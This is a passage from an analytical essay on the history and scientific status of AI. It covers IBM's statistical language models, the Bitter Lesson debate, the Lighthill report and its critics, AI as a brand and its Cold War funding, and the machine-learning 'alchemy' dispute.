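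P(W) is the chance that anyone would say those words in the first place. The group called its estimate of this the "language model", a term that Jelinek says the group invented. At first the researchers avoided the problem by having people read sentences generated by a small artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." When they moved on to office prose in about 1978, they needed an estimate for real English. Stan Petrick, one of the linguists, had told them not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, suggested counting three-word sequences in a large body of text, on the assumption that each word depends only on the two before it.

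Suppose the recogniser has to choose between "please sign the form" and "please sign the farm", and the speaker's mumbling makes the sound fit "farm" three times better. The invented numbers below are for a text of a million words.

| | "form" | "farm" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences after "sign the" (which occurs 200 times) | 40 | 0 |
| Occurrences after "the" (which occurs 50,000 times) | 500 | 50 |
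| Occurrences anywhere | 1,000 | 100 |
| Estimated chance of the word after "sign the" | 0.1231 | 0.00031 |
| Chance of the sound, given the word | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.00123 | 0.0000093 |

With the zero in the first row, the program could never transcribe "sign the farm over to his son". The group therefore mixed three estimates: how often the word follows the previous two words, how often it follows the previous one, and how often it occurs at all. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate for "form" is 0.6 × 40/200 + 0.3 × 500/50,000 + 0.1 × 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1231. The same calculation for "farm" gives 0.00031. Once the sound, which favoured "farm", is included, "form" is still about 130 times as likely. The rest of the sentence is the same in both cases and doesn't affect the choice.

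The program has only the counts, so it doesn't represent that "form" is a noun, that a form is a piece of paper, or that people sign forms to agree to things. It also looks back only two words. In "the forms that he left on the desk were blank", the verb has to agree with "forms", but the program would use only "the desk", after which "was" is probably much more common. The method has no way to represent subject-verb agreement, which is a basic rule of English.

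### From office letters to translation

The group named its system Tangora, after a typist who typed 147 words a minute for an hour in 1923. It had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and required the speaker to pause between words. The researchers trained it separately for each person. Jelinek says it ran in essentially real time by 1984, as he had promised his managers. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, says a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. Perhaps they have different hardware in mind, since Jelinek's plan relied on array processors.

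Counting required far more machine-readable text than most people had in the 1970s. IBM's largest supply was the 100 million words of legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust charges. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science sums up the IBM group's outlook as "There's no data like more data."

Jelinek writes that the researchers were dissatisfied with a crude model based on counting and "sure" that grammar would improve on it. They tried adding the parts of speech of the preceding words, which didn't help. They also tried grouping contexts with decision trees, which helped too little to justify the added complexity. These results are the most persuasive part of the story because they contradicted the researchers' own expectations.

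In 1987 they turned to translation and used the same formula with different letters. To translate a French sentence F, the program treats it as if it were a garbled version of an English sentence E, and looks for the E that maximises P(E) × P(F given E). The data came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which were published in both languages. None of the researchers spoke French when they began. They submitted their first results to a 1988 conference on computational linguistics, and an anonymous referee rejected the paper, writing, "The crude force of computers is not science."

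Success in translation upset people more than success in transcription had. Green, following Li, explains that critics could dismiss the success in speech as a matter of acoustics, which had never been the linguists' territory. They couldn't dismiss translation that way, because the whole task is to preserve meaning.

The group next worked on parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In 1987 it commissioned a *treebank*, a large collection of sentences with their structures marked by hand, from the University of Lancaster. Jelinek wanted quantity more than quality, and preferred intelligent native speakers to experts. Lancaster housewives did the work, led by someone Jelinek describes only as a high-school drop-out. The group then used the treebank to develop a statistical parser called SPATTER. By about 1992, according to Haigh, statistical parsing had entered the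 mainstream and was displacing hand-written rules, with some help from shared evaluations sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency. A conference tutorial, *Natural Language Understanding* (2015), lists handwriting recognition, spelling correction and sentence completion among the products that use the same formula.

Haigh notes that ARPA classed its speech project as artificial intelligence but IBM did not think of Jelinek's work that way, which makes it harder to credit all this to AI.

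### Data, then computation

Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, announced an article that turned this experience into a general argument. He had written it with Alon Halevy and Peter Norvig, also of Google. They wanted researchers to "stop acting as if our goal is to author extremely elegant theories" and to accept complexity. Their title plays on an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner about how strangely well mathematics suits physics. Language, they argued, isn't like that, and a large enough collection of examples will capture regularities that no short theory can. They also explained why transcription and translation had succeeded before some tasks that look easier. People transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, so millions of correct answers already exist. (Norvig later defended this outlook against Chomsky.)

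At least some of the progress in image recognition between 2012 and 2017 must have come from bigger networks and faster machines rather than more data. *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Gupta, 2017) noted that image-recognition networks had grown from 7 layers to 101 since 2012 and computing power had risen every year, while the available data sets had not kept pace.

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers should favor methods that can use more computation, because computing gets exponentially cheaper. Over the few years of a typical project, the available computation looks fixed, so the obvious way for researchers to improve a program is to add what they know about the subject. He says this always helps at first and is satisfying. But the available computation soon grows enormously, and a program full of its designers' knowledge is often too complicated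 to use it. The two general methods that can are search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

Sutton gave four examples. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion. This dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they objected that people don't play that way. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. His third example was speech recognition, and his fourth was computer vision, where researchers had designed detectors for edges and simple shapes. Neural networks that learn their own detectors replaced all of these.

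Four successes, chosen afterwards by someone who had favored them, don't establish a law. But the argument also explains why the same ideas failed when people first tried them, which the examples alone don't. The hostile referee of 1988 pointed out that Warren Weaver had suggested a statistical approach to translation by 1949 and that everyone had rejected it by 1950. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) describes language research as swinging every couple of decades between empiricism, which learns from data, and rationalism, which starts from theory. Empiricists led in the 1950s and 1990s, and rationalists in the 1970s. If that pattern had held, rationalism would have returned in the 2010s, but the decade brought deep learning instead, as one would expect if cheaper computing rather than fashion had been driving the change.

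*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that explicit rules became central because computation was scarce, which makes the earlier researchers' reliance on them look more reasonable. It compares the rules to traffic lights. A driver can't calculate the path of every nearby car and pedestrian, so the lights reduce the problem to something a person can handle. Simon's own theory of *bounded rationality* makes a similar point about humans, holding that they make decisions with limited knowledge and limited time to think.

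Sutton wanted "agents that can discover like we can", not applied engineering. One of his objections to building in human discoveries was that it makes the process of discovery harder to understand. In the terms used for the founders, he wants a general theory of intelligence. His lesson also leaves open how broad a system should be. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson and still recommends specialised systems, on the grounds that a system can specialise in a domain without its designers building in any knowledge of that domain.

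### How much human design remained

Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He thought Sutton had overlooked most of the human work, and he took his main example from Sutton's own list of successes. The networks that label images use *convolution*, which applies the same small detector at every position in a picture, so the network can recognize a cat wherever it sits. People designed that in because they already knew that objects move around. They also choose the rest of the network's structure and how to train it, and they label the examples. Brooks called this "sleight of hand" because the human effort had moved elsewhere, out of the program.

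IBM's recogniser supports Brooks to some extent. People supplied its pronouncing dictionary and the idea that words consist of about fifty basic speech sounds. The group later refined this by modelling each sound together with its neighbours on either side. Fifty sounds give 125,000 such combinations (50 × 50 × 50), too many to estimate, so a learning procedure sorted them into fewer groups. The system learned a great deal, but within a framework that a phonetician would recognise. The treebank supports Brooks more strongly, because people had to decide what a correct parse was before any program could learn to produce one.

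Still, Sutton's claim was about building in less knowledge as computation grows, and he mentioned convolution as one of the few things still built in. Language models build in even less. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) points out that they use none of the parsers, logical forms or knowledge representations that dominated AI in the late twentieth century. Their designers' chief invention, a mechanism called *attention*, lets a network process a whole sequence in parallel. Finding it took ingenuity, but it exploits how computers work more than how English works.

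Some enthusiasts turned the lesson into the slogan "scale is all you need". *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) argues that scale is necessary but can't by itself explain recent progress. That seems right, and it is consistent with Sutton's essay, because somebody has to find the methods that improve with scale.

Brooks also objected to the resources the approach required. Self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for their computers, while a human brain runs on 20. Only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, and chips were improving more slowly. These problems were real, but they did not stop the approach, because companies were willing to buy vastly more chips. His remark that a person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs billions has held up better. It suggests that these systems learn differently from people, which matters a lot for explaining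 minds but much less for building systems when billions of examples are available.

### What psychology and neuroscience contributed

The methods that prevailed, and even the digital computer, also owe something to the study of brains and animals. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* notes that John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design cited only one work, a founding paper of computational neuroscience.

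Neural networks are the clearest example of AI drawing on research into the brain and mind. According to *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning*, early theories of the brain by Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Donald Hebb inspired Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of the late 1950s. Rosenblatt meant it to mimic the eye. A 400-pixel camera served as the retina and fed 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. Training strengthened or weakened the weights. *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* traces convolution to the Neocognitron, a model based on experiments on the visual cortex. Psychologists also helped develop the training method that later networks use, as the careers of Rumelhart and Hinton show.

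Reinforcement learning, Sutton's own subject, began with a complaint about AI that came from psychology. As a student at Stanford in the mid-1970s, he read what he could find on machine learning and was disappointed that most of it was about learning from examples, whereas animals act to get rewards. "I knew from psychology that animals do very different things," he says in Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work*.

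Learning from rewards is difficult because they may come late. A chess player learns the result only after dozens of moves. In *temporal difference learning*, which Sutton developed, the program keeps a running prediction of the outcome. If it captures a piece and the prediction rises, the rise serves as a reward for the move. Neuroscientists later found a signal much like this in the brain's dopamine system. The ACM, the computing society that gives the Turing Award, says that algorithms from reinforcement learning now best explain a wide range of findings about dopamine.

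How much AI owes to the study of minds and brains depends on what counts as a contribution. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that the brain only loosely inspired AI researchers and that ideas mostly went from AI to the study of the brain. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* traces much of reinforcement learning to control theory and adds that the connection to dopamine came later. This is consistent with Sutton's recollection, since he started from animal behaviour, not neurons. The *transformer*, the attention-based design behind today's language models, did not come from the study of the brain.

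AI researchers dropped theories about what people know and how they consciously reason, such as grammars, chess principles and logical rules, but they went on borrowing from theories of how animals learn and how nerve cells connect. It is therefore too sweeping to say that AI advanced when it stopped copying theories of the mind. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that deep learning partly vindicates *associationism*, an old school of psychology that explained the mind by one gradual learning process working across every subject. He adds that the networks go well beyond anything its founders imagined.

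*A critique of pure learning* responded to the familiar argument that AI needn't copy brains, just as aeroplanes don't copy birds, by pointing out that an aeroplane can't dive into the water to catch a fish. On this view, people want machines with abilities so close to human ones that only something built like a brain could provide them. Transformers are strong evidence against this view, because they are quite unlike brains and do a great many of the things people wanted.

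### Whether language models follow the lesson

Many people have cited the Bitter Lesson as a reason to build ever larger language models. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel asked Sutton whether these models were an example of it. Sutton was ambivalent, saying that they are clearly a way to use massive computation but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another case of the lesson.

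Patel thought developers could start with human text and add learning from experience later. Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge had always been possible, but in practice had always turned out badly because people got locked into it. Results in Go support Sutton. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, was much stronger. In a follow-up, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel accepted some of the criticisms but still held that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. The evidence so far favors Patel. Developers do train language models further by reinforcement learning, with excellent results in mathematics and programming, and no system that learned from experience alone has come near them in breadth.

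Sutton's reasons came largely from psychology. He said that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, that nobody shows a squirrel the right action to copy, and that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel objected that squirrels don't go to the moon. He thought children and whole cultures rely heavily on imitation, for example to learn how to hunt seals. Sutton called imitation a small addition to more basic kinds of learning. They were arguing about how minds work, and both expected the answer to help decide how to build a machine.

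Sutton also played down his own essay. "The bitter lesson, who cares about that?" he said, and called it an observation about one seventy-year period that need not hold for the next seventy. When Patel asked why some networks apply what they have learned to new cases better than others, Sutton said that nothing in the standard training method ensures that a network will do this well, and that researchers try different designs until they find one that works. Brooks had said much the same in 2019.

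## The case that the two aims never formed one science

Langley and Sutton disagree about whether AI research went wrong, but both assume that the field once had a central question. Other critics deny this, arguing that explaining minds and making useful machines never belonged to one science that researchers could have abandoned. James Lighthill argued this in 1972 by examining the purpose of each kind of AI research. Historians have since reached a similar conclusion by studying where the field's name and funding came from.

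### Lighthill's categories

Lighthill sorted AI research into categories A, B and C according to its long-term purpose.

Category A was *advanced automation*, which aims to replace people with machines for specific purposes. His examples included reading handwriting, translating, assembling products and working out a chemical's structure from laboratory measurements. He saw this work as a natural extension of ordinary automation and thought the two should compete on equal terms. Conventional control engineering was a strong competitor. One British firm had used it to build an automatic landing system that performed better than human pilots, and the regulator had demanded a failure rate below one in ten million.

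Category C was *computer-based research on the central nervous system*, in which a scientist builds a computer model of, say, visual memory or part of the cerebellum and compares its behaviour with experimental data. Lighthill also put the psychology of language and learning in this category.

Lighthill thought both purposes were clear and respectable but had little to do with each other. An engineer who wants a machine to read letters needn't care how the brain reads them, even though people in both categories talk about "learning" and "pattern recognition". Each category had closer ties to neighbouring fields outside AI than to the other category. If the two had made up the whole field, Lighthill would have given them separate funding and separate departments.

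So the unity of AI depended on category B, which stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing useful human work, so the category included chess programs and programs that stacked imaginary blocks. He took seriously the argument that such work might supply ideas to A and C, but he didn't think it had done so.

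Lighthill thought the main obstacle was the *combinatorial explosion*. A program with ten options at every step has 1,000 possible three-step plans to check and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. Programmers got round this by adding human knowledge about which possibilities were worth trying. He argued that if a chess program plays fairly well because people have told it what a good position looks like, then most of the intelligence is theirs, and there is little reason to expect the program's methods to work elsewhere. He found the record encouraging for specialised programs and "wholly discouraging" for general-purpose ones.

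In a postscript, Lighthill discussed an apparent exception, a doctoral thesis by Terry Winograd at MIT. Winograd's program could hold a conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, move them on request and query an ambiguous command. Some researchers took it as a sign that the field was unified. Lighthill admired the thesis enormously, but he credited its main achievement to category C, as a contribution to the theory of how people use language. He also doubted that the methods would extend much further, since a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about a few blocks. His classification is open to the objection that if the successes of category B count for C, it is hard to see how B could ever succeed.

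### What the replies established

The Science Research Council published the survey with four responses, which Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the fullest response and proposed that B should stand for *basic* research. This research would seek a general theory of intelligence by finding the mechanisms that could produce intelligent behaviour, describing them formally and discovering the general principles behind them.

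Sutherland used the limits of short-term memory to explain how basic research differs from psychology. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. A psychologist in category C has to build that limit into a model, because the model should make the mistakes that people make. A basic researcher can ignore it as an accident of the human brain. An engineer in category A wants the most economical machine for the job, which may not be intelligent.

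This was also McCarthy's objection. He thought one could study problem-solving apart from both applications and brains because animals, people and machines face much the same world, in which objects move, the effects of actions are only partly predictable and nobody has complete information. He also used the landing system to argue against Lighthill. It worked because radio signals guided the aircraft to a straight runway that somebody had guaranteed to be clear. McCarthy thought that landing on a dirt strip without radio would require AI, because a machine would have to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from the roads and notice any cows or potholes.

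McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, gave *nonmonotonic reasoning* as an example of what the general study had discovered. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it can. If you hear that Tweety is a bird, you conclude that Tweety can fly, and you take it back when you learn that Tweety is a penguin. In the late 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers worked out formal systems that allow this. McCarthy said that leaving nonmonotonic reasoning out of an account of the last twenty years of AI was like leaving quarks out of an account of the last thirty years of physics.

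Donald Michie, who had founded the machine intelligence group at Edinburgh, objected to treating robots as the bridge. He argued that for researchers a robot was test equipment, like a wind tunnel. Aircraft design and the study of birds are connected by aerodynamics, whose laws hold for both, rather than by the building of wind tunnels. AI needed an equivalent, which Michie called "Intelligence Theory", and he admitted that it was still "at a primitive stage". He then somewhat weakened his case by asking the council to judge researchers by how far they advanced computer programming, which would be an odd way to test a theory of intelligence.

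Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. Sutherland had credited basic AI research with several ideas that helped programmers everywhere, and Needham replied that some of them were older or came from other fields. He did credit it with one general principle, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael about finding the shortest route. Their method, A*, adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance remaining, and explores the route with the smallest total next. It always finds the shortest route as long as the estimates are never too high. On a road map, straight-line distance is a safe estimate, because no road is shorter than a straight line. The theorem applies just as well to a robot crossing a room or a program solving a sliding puzzle, so it has the generality that Sutherland wanted. But as Haigh notes in Communications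 of the ACM, Edsger Dijkstra had already created a closely related method in work that had no connection with AI, so finding the principle didn't require a science of intelligence.

The fourth response came from Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had moved to Edinburgh to study how the brain stores and retrieves information. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) places him firmly on Lighthill's side. Longuet-Higgins did think that the main justification for AI was what it could reveal about human thought, and he coined the term "cognitive science" in his response. But he thought Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. At the end of his response, he also expressed sympathy for Sutherland's basic category. Following a conversation at a cocktail party and reading an aunt's handwriting both seemed to him to require the same general skill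 of bringing together a wide range of knowledge very quickly.

Sutherland, McCarthy and Michie were right that Lighthill had overlooked a possible science. He asked mainly what category B did for A and C, and never properly considered whether it had a subject of its own. The three critics had much more trouble showing that the science already existed. The best later example may be Sutton's temporal difference learning, which is useful to engineers and helps to explain the brain's dopamine system. It links A and C in the way Lighthill thought nobody was managing to do, although one such link is not enough to unify a field.

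### Lighthill's reasons, and his funder's

Jon Agar, a historian of science, went through Lighthill's papers to find out why he had criticized category B so harshly. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment. According to an obituary Agar cites, he once delayed an important paper for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers.

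This explains his approval of category A better than his approval of C, which he described as the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake. Perhaps he cared more generally about whether anyone outside the field could show that the researchers were wrong. A customer can reject a machine that doesn't work, and an experimenter can contradict a model of the brain. It was much less clear who could show that a program for stacking simulated blocks had failed.

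Agar found that Lighthill spent thirty-nine days on his report, at £12.60 a day. Michie complained that Lighthill hadn't consulted the leading Americans and had named them in his acknowledgements only because he had read their work. But Lighthill may have got his categories from Michie. In a 1964 survey of British computing, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with computer science and automation at one end, computer-based research on the nervous system at the other, and a question mark on the bar between them. Lighthill's division of the field is so similar that Agar thinks he must have taken it from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

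The Science Research Council presented the survey as independent, but Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer". Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, and says the survey was specifically intended to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The circumstances make this plausible. *Comments on Martin Lam's Article* reports that the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, personally commissioned the survey after reading a draft of an official review that had marked machine intelligence for more support. In 1982 Lighthill wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Longuet-Higgins was hardly a neutral witness either, since Bushell describes friction in the Edinburgh department over administration and access to computers, serious enough for the university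 to consider moving his group out.

None of this refutes Lighthill, but one exchange suggests that his standard was too strict for any difficult science. In June 1973, McCarthy, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated him at the Royal Institution for BBC television. McCarthy recalled defending AI by pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, a leading expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy was "completely floored". He was later disappointed that the BBC cut the exchange, because he thought it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science.

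### The twenty-five-year forecast

Lighthill predicted that the field would split over the next twenty-five years. Automation researchers would specialise and move closer to industry, while people who modelled the brain would join psychology and neurobiology. Category B would lose prestige and eventually funding. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000. In a 1986 interview that Agar cites, he said that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

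He had good grounds for saying so. The expert systems that succeeded did so because their builders put in detailed knowledge of one domain. Brooks, Nilsson and Langley later complained about the retreat into specialities that he had foreseen. Many researchers who wanted to explain minds now called themselves cognitive scientists. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, adds the example of theorem-proving programs. Later ones were far more capable than Newell and Simon's, but their makers didn't claim to imitate human thought or call the work AI.

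Lighthill had also suggested computer chess as a way to decide between his view and more hopeful ones, since the best programs of 1972 played only like good club players. In 1997, exactly when his twenty-five years ran out, a program beat the world champion, which contradicted his low opinion of machines' prospects. But because the program relied on massive search, its win also supports his claim that automation and the study of the mind would diverge.

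The institutions did not split, however. Haigh counted 1,241 members of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. A national association for AI followed in 1979. People with very different purposes evidently still wanted to meet under one name.

Lighthill was also wrong about what would make automation work. He thought programs succeeded to the extent that people supplied them with detailed knowledge of the problem. He doubted that a machine could learn to recognise words from many speakers unless the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. The IBM group later got further in speech and translation by counting words than others had by writing grammars. Today a single large language model can do several of the jobs he listed separately under category A, without anyone having programmed it with expert knowledge of each. That came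 after his deadline, so it counts against the reasoning behind his forecast but not the forecast itself. He had a stronger case for separating A from C, since engineers can still build a much better language model without learning anything about the brain.

### AI as a brand

In his response to Lighthill, Needham called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a very mixed bunch of activities, and suggested that people might be better off forgetting it. Several historians have since examined the label more closely.

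Haigh is writing a history of AI with the working title *The Brand That Wouldn't Die*. He argues that researchers at a few elite institutions used the name to connect their work with lofty goals, win support and strengthen their position in computer science. In slides for a 2023 talk, he says that all disciplines are brands in a sense, although AI is unusually vague about which methods it covers. People often judge a branded product by its associations without examining the product. Similarly, calling a route-finding program AI makes it seem related to the mind and a step towards a much larger goal. George Dantzig's linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of limits, is just as useful for problems too large to search in full, but nobody has ever called it AI or expected it to explain thought.

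The name "AI" has also stayed in use while its meaning changed. From the 1970s to the 1990s, it mostly meant symbolic programs, and people who worked on neural networks used other names, such as pattern recognition. Now it refers mainly to neural networks. The name had rivals from the start. McCarthy later wrote that he had wanted to escape from *cybernetics*, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, so that he would not have to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him.

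Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is much more hostile. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she calls the name a marketing term from its first use. She says that McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would cover their diverse problems and appeal to a funder. In her view, they also avoided having to support their main claim, that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, by calling it a conjecture. This last criticism is a little unfair, since "conjecture" is the honest word for a claim that one can't yet prove.

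Bender thinks the name "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Today it covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, match photographs of faces, choose moves in Go and generate text. She argues that sellers group them to create the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly, when "they are all purpose-built". Protein programs and face-matchers are purpose-built, but large language models are not. Bender also grants that AI has been an approach to cognitive science, so marketing can't be the only reason for the grouping.

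### Cold War readings

Other historians put more weight on the institutions behind AI than on its name. Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* (1996) that, under ARPA's influence, AI became part of an impossible attempt to seal the United States inside a bubble of high technology. Haigh summarises both this argument and Yarden Katz's view that changes of technique distract people from AI's constant service to militarism, imperialism and capitalism.

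In *Inventing Intelligence*, Penn (2020) makes a more detailed case based on the early careers of four researchers. He links Simon's work to management science and operations research (the mathematical study of how to run large organisations), Rosenblatt's to economics and statistics, McCarthy's to automatic coding and teaching, and Minsky's to cybernetics. Penn places this work in the context of American military and industrial priorities between about 1952 and 1961. He argues that comparing minds with computers helped make it seem normal to organise people's behaviour mathematically.

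There is good evidence for the connection with management. According to Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, J. C. Shaw, who wrote the Logic Theorist with Newell and Simon, said he saw AI as a way to go beyond the limits of operations research. The connection didn't last long, though. Simon wrote that the two fields separated after about 1960.

Haigh accepts that the military paid for much of early AI but doubts that it got what it paid for. Military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of federal research and development money in the 1950s, so AI was not unusual in relying on them. AI received little compared with air defence and missile guidance, and ARPA funded its favoured laboratories without requiring formal competition or a promise of specific results. Haigh therefore sees the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of this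 money to their own obsessions. Minsky said that defence money did less intellectual damage than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have. McCarthy, who grew up in a communist family, visited the Soviet Union five times during the 1960s.

Philip Agre, who earned his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory and later became a social scientist, experienced this freedom himself. In a passage that Haigh quotes, he wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". A foundation that supported military research paid for his first five years as a graduate student, and he spent part of his time in the laboratory reading phenomenology and literary theory.

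But Agre didn't think this freedom proved that researchers were independent. In his view, they and their sponsors shared an outlook in which a mind, like a command centre, takes in information, makes a plan and carries it out. "Planning" and "vision" could be scientific problems to a researcher and military capabilities to an official, so nobody had to give orders. His argument is better than Edwards's or Katz's because it explains how military priorities could have affected the content of AI even if every researcher felt free.

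The researchers and the Pentagon didn't necessarily want the same thing. In 1973 Congress prohibited ARPA from funding work without direct military relevance, and McCarthy complained that American laboratories then had to turn to short-range projects. If the earlier research had been what the military needed, the new rule should have made little difference. Haigh seems to be right about what the founders were trying to do, and Agre about why their ideas suited their funders.

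### Whether mixed motives matter

Lighthill wondered whether men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives "have nothing whatever to do with" the scientific value of the work. The same reasoning applies to Agar's criticism of Lighthill. The funder's influence is a reason to check Lighthill's argument carefully, but it can't show that category B had a subject of its own. The reasoning also applies to much of what Edwards and Penn say about the founders. Physicists took far more military money in the same years, and few people conclude from this that they had no real interest in matter.

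Motives do matter to the narrower question of whether the founders meant what they said about understanding intelligence. The best evidence is what they did when neither a sponsor nor the brand required it. Newell and Simon compared GPS with a student's commentary, which made the program no more useful to the Air Force, and for years they avoided the name "artificial intelligence". So the people who tried hardest to explain minds had the least use for the brand, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scientific aim was only a sales pitch. The Dartmouth meeting fits that idea better, because its organisers raised money for joint research that hardly happened.

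Even so, people can sincerely want to understand intelligence without sharing a science. McCarthy, Minsky and Simon drew on different fields and defined success differently. Uniting their work would have required something like Michie's aerodynamics, a body of theory that applied to both brains and machines, and Michie himself said this theory had barely begun. Langley and his allies therefore can't claim that the field lost a unified science, but they can say that most researchers gave up trying to create one, much as Lighthill predicted.

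## The case that science is returning through the study of trained models

Donald Michie wanted a theory that would explain both brains and machines, as aerodynamics explains the flight of both birds and aircraft. He never got one, but AI researchers now have machines complicated enough to need investigating. Developers choose a large language model's design, training method and training text, but training sets its connection strengths, and the developers find out afterwards what the model can do. Some researchers therefore conclude that AI is becoming an empirical science that studies the systems it builds.

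### An "ersatz" natural science

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made this argument in Communications of the ACM in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Some researchers had just begun to suspect that DALL-E, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, had a secret language. Others had found that GPT-3 answered reasoning questions better when the user added "Let's think step by step". Nobody had designed either effect. Kambhampati thought the people making these discoveries were acting like naturalists studying an alien organism. He contrasted them with civil engineers, who don't celebrate when a bridge does something it wasn't designed to do.

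Kambhampati expected the study of large models to become "a kind of natural science, even if an ersatz one". Researchers would observe what a model can do, remove parts of it to see what stops working, and manage without proofs, as biologists do. They could intervene far more precisely than anyone can in a living animal. But he doubted that anyone could prove a large model accurate or fair, so researchers would have to give up computer science's old hope that a program can be correct by construction. The word "ersatz" also points to a question that zoologists don't face, namely which poorly understood organisms people should create.

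This shows that AI researchers have something to investigate, but not that they are investigating it scientifically. A cook who changes a recipe until the cake rises is also investigating, but only by trial and error. Machine learning researchers had already argued in public about whether their own field relied on much more than trial and error.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google accepted the Test of Time award at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference, for an earlier paper. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said in his talk, according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017). He meant that researchers had many techniques that worked but few explanations of why. One example was batch normalisation, a routine adjustment of the signals inside a network during training. Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, who shared the award, wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy*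 (2017) that they admired the technique but didn't understand it.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. Theorists, he said, prefer simple phenomena and won't take up a complicated one until it has practical importance. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. In his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, because no theorem guaranteed that training would converge. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

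Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, later objected in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* that the inventions on LeCun's list were "built atop natural science". He is partly right, since the builders of the first steam engines knew from experiments on air pressure that a vacuum could move a piston. But they had no theory of heat, so LeCun's steam engine example mostly holds.

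LeCun's history is a good answer to anyone who demands theorems first, but Rahimi and Recht said they were asking for better experiments. They complained that researchers had come to treat experimental work as "beating benchmarks" or "trying things until they work", whereas a physicist would run simple controlled tests to explain a puzzling result. As an example of what such tests can show, they discussed gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which reduces the error by changing the connection strengths a little at a time. Networks trained with faster procedures often do worse on new examples. Rahimi and Recht thought this was because researchers had kept adjusting their network designs until gradient descent could train them, so the surviving designs suited it. They did not think gradient descent had any special power to learn.

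Someone who looked only at the final scores would miss this. McCarthy made a very similar complaint about chess programmers in 1974. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, a later paper by Rahimi and several colleagues proposed that researchers delete the parts of a new algorithm one at a time and check whether the rest still works.

The case that science is returning depends on whether anyone can now predict what a trained network will do before testing it, or explain afterwards what it did. The best predictions come from scaling laws.

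### Predicting the loss

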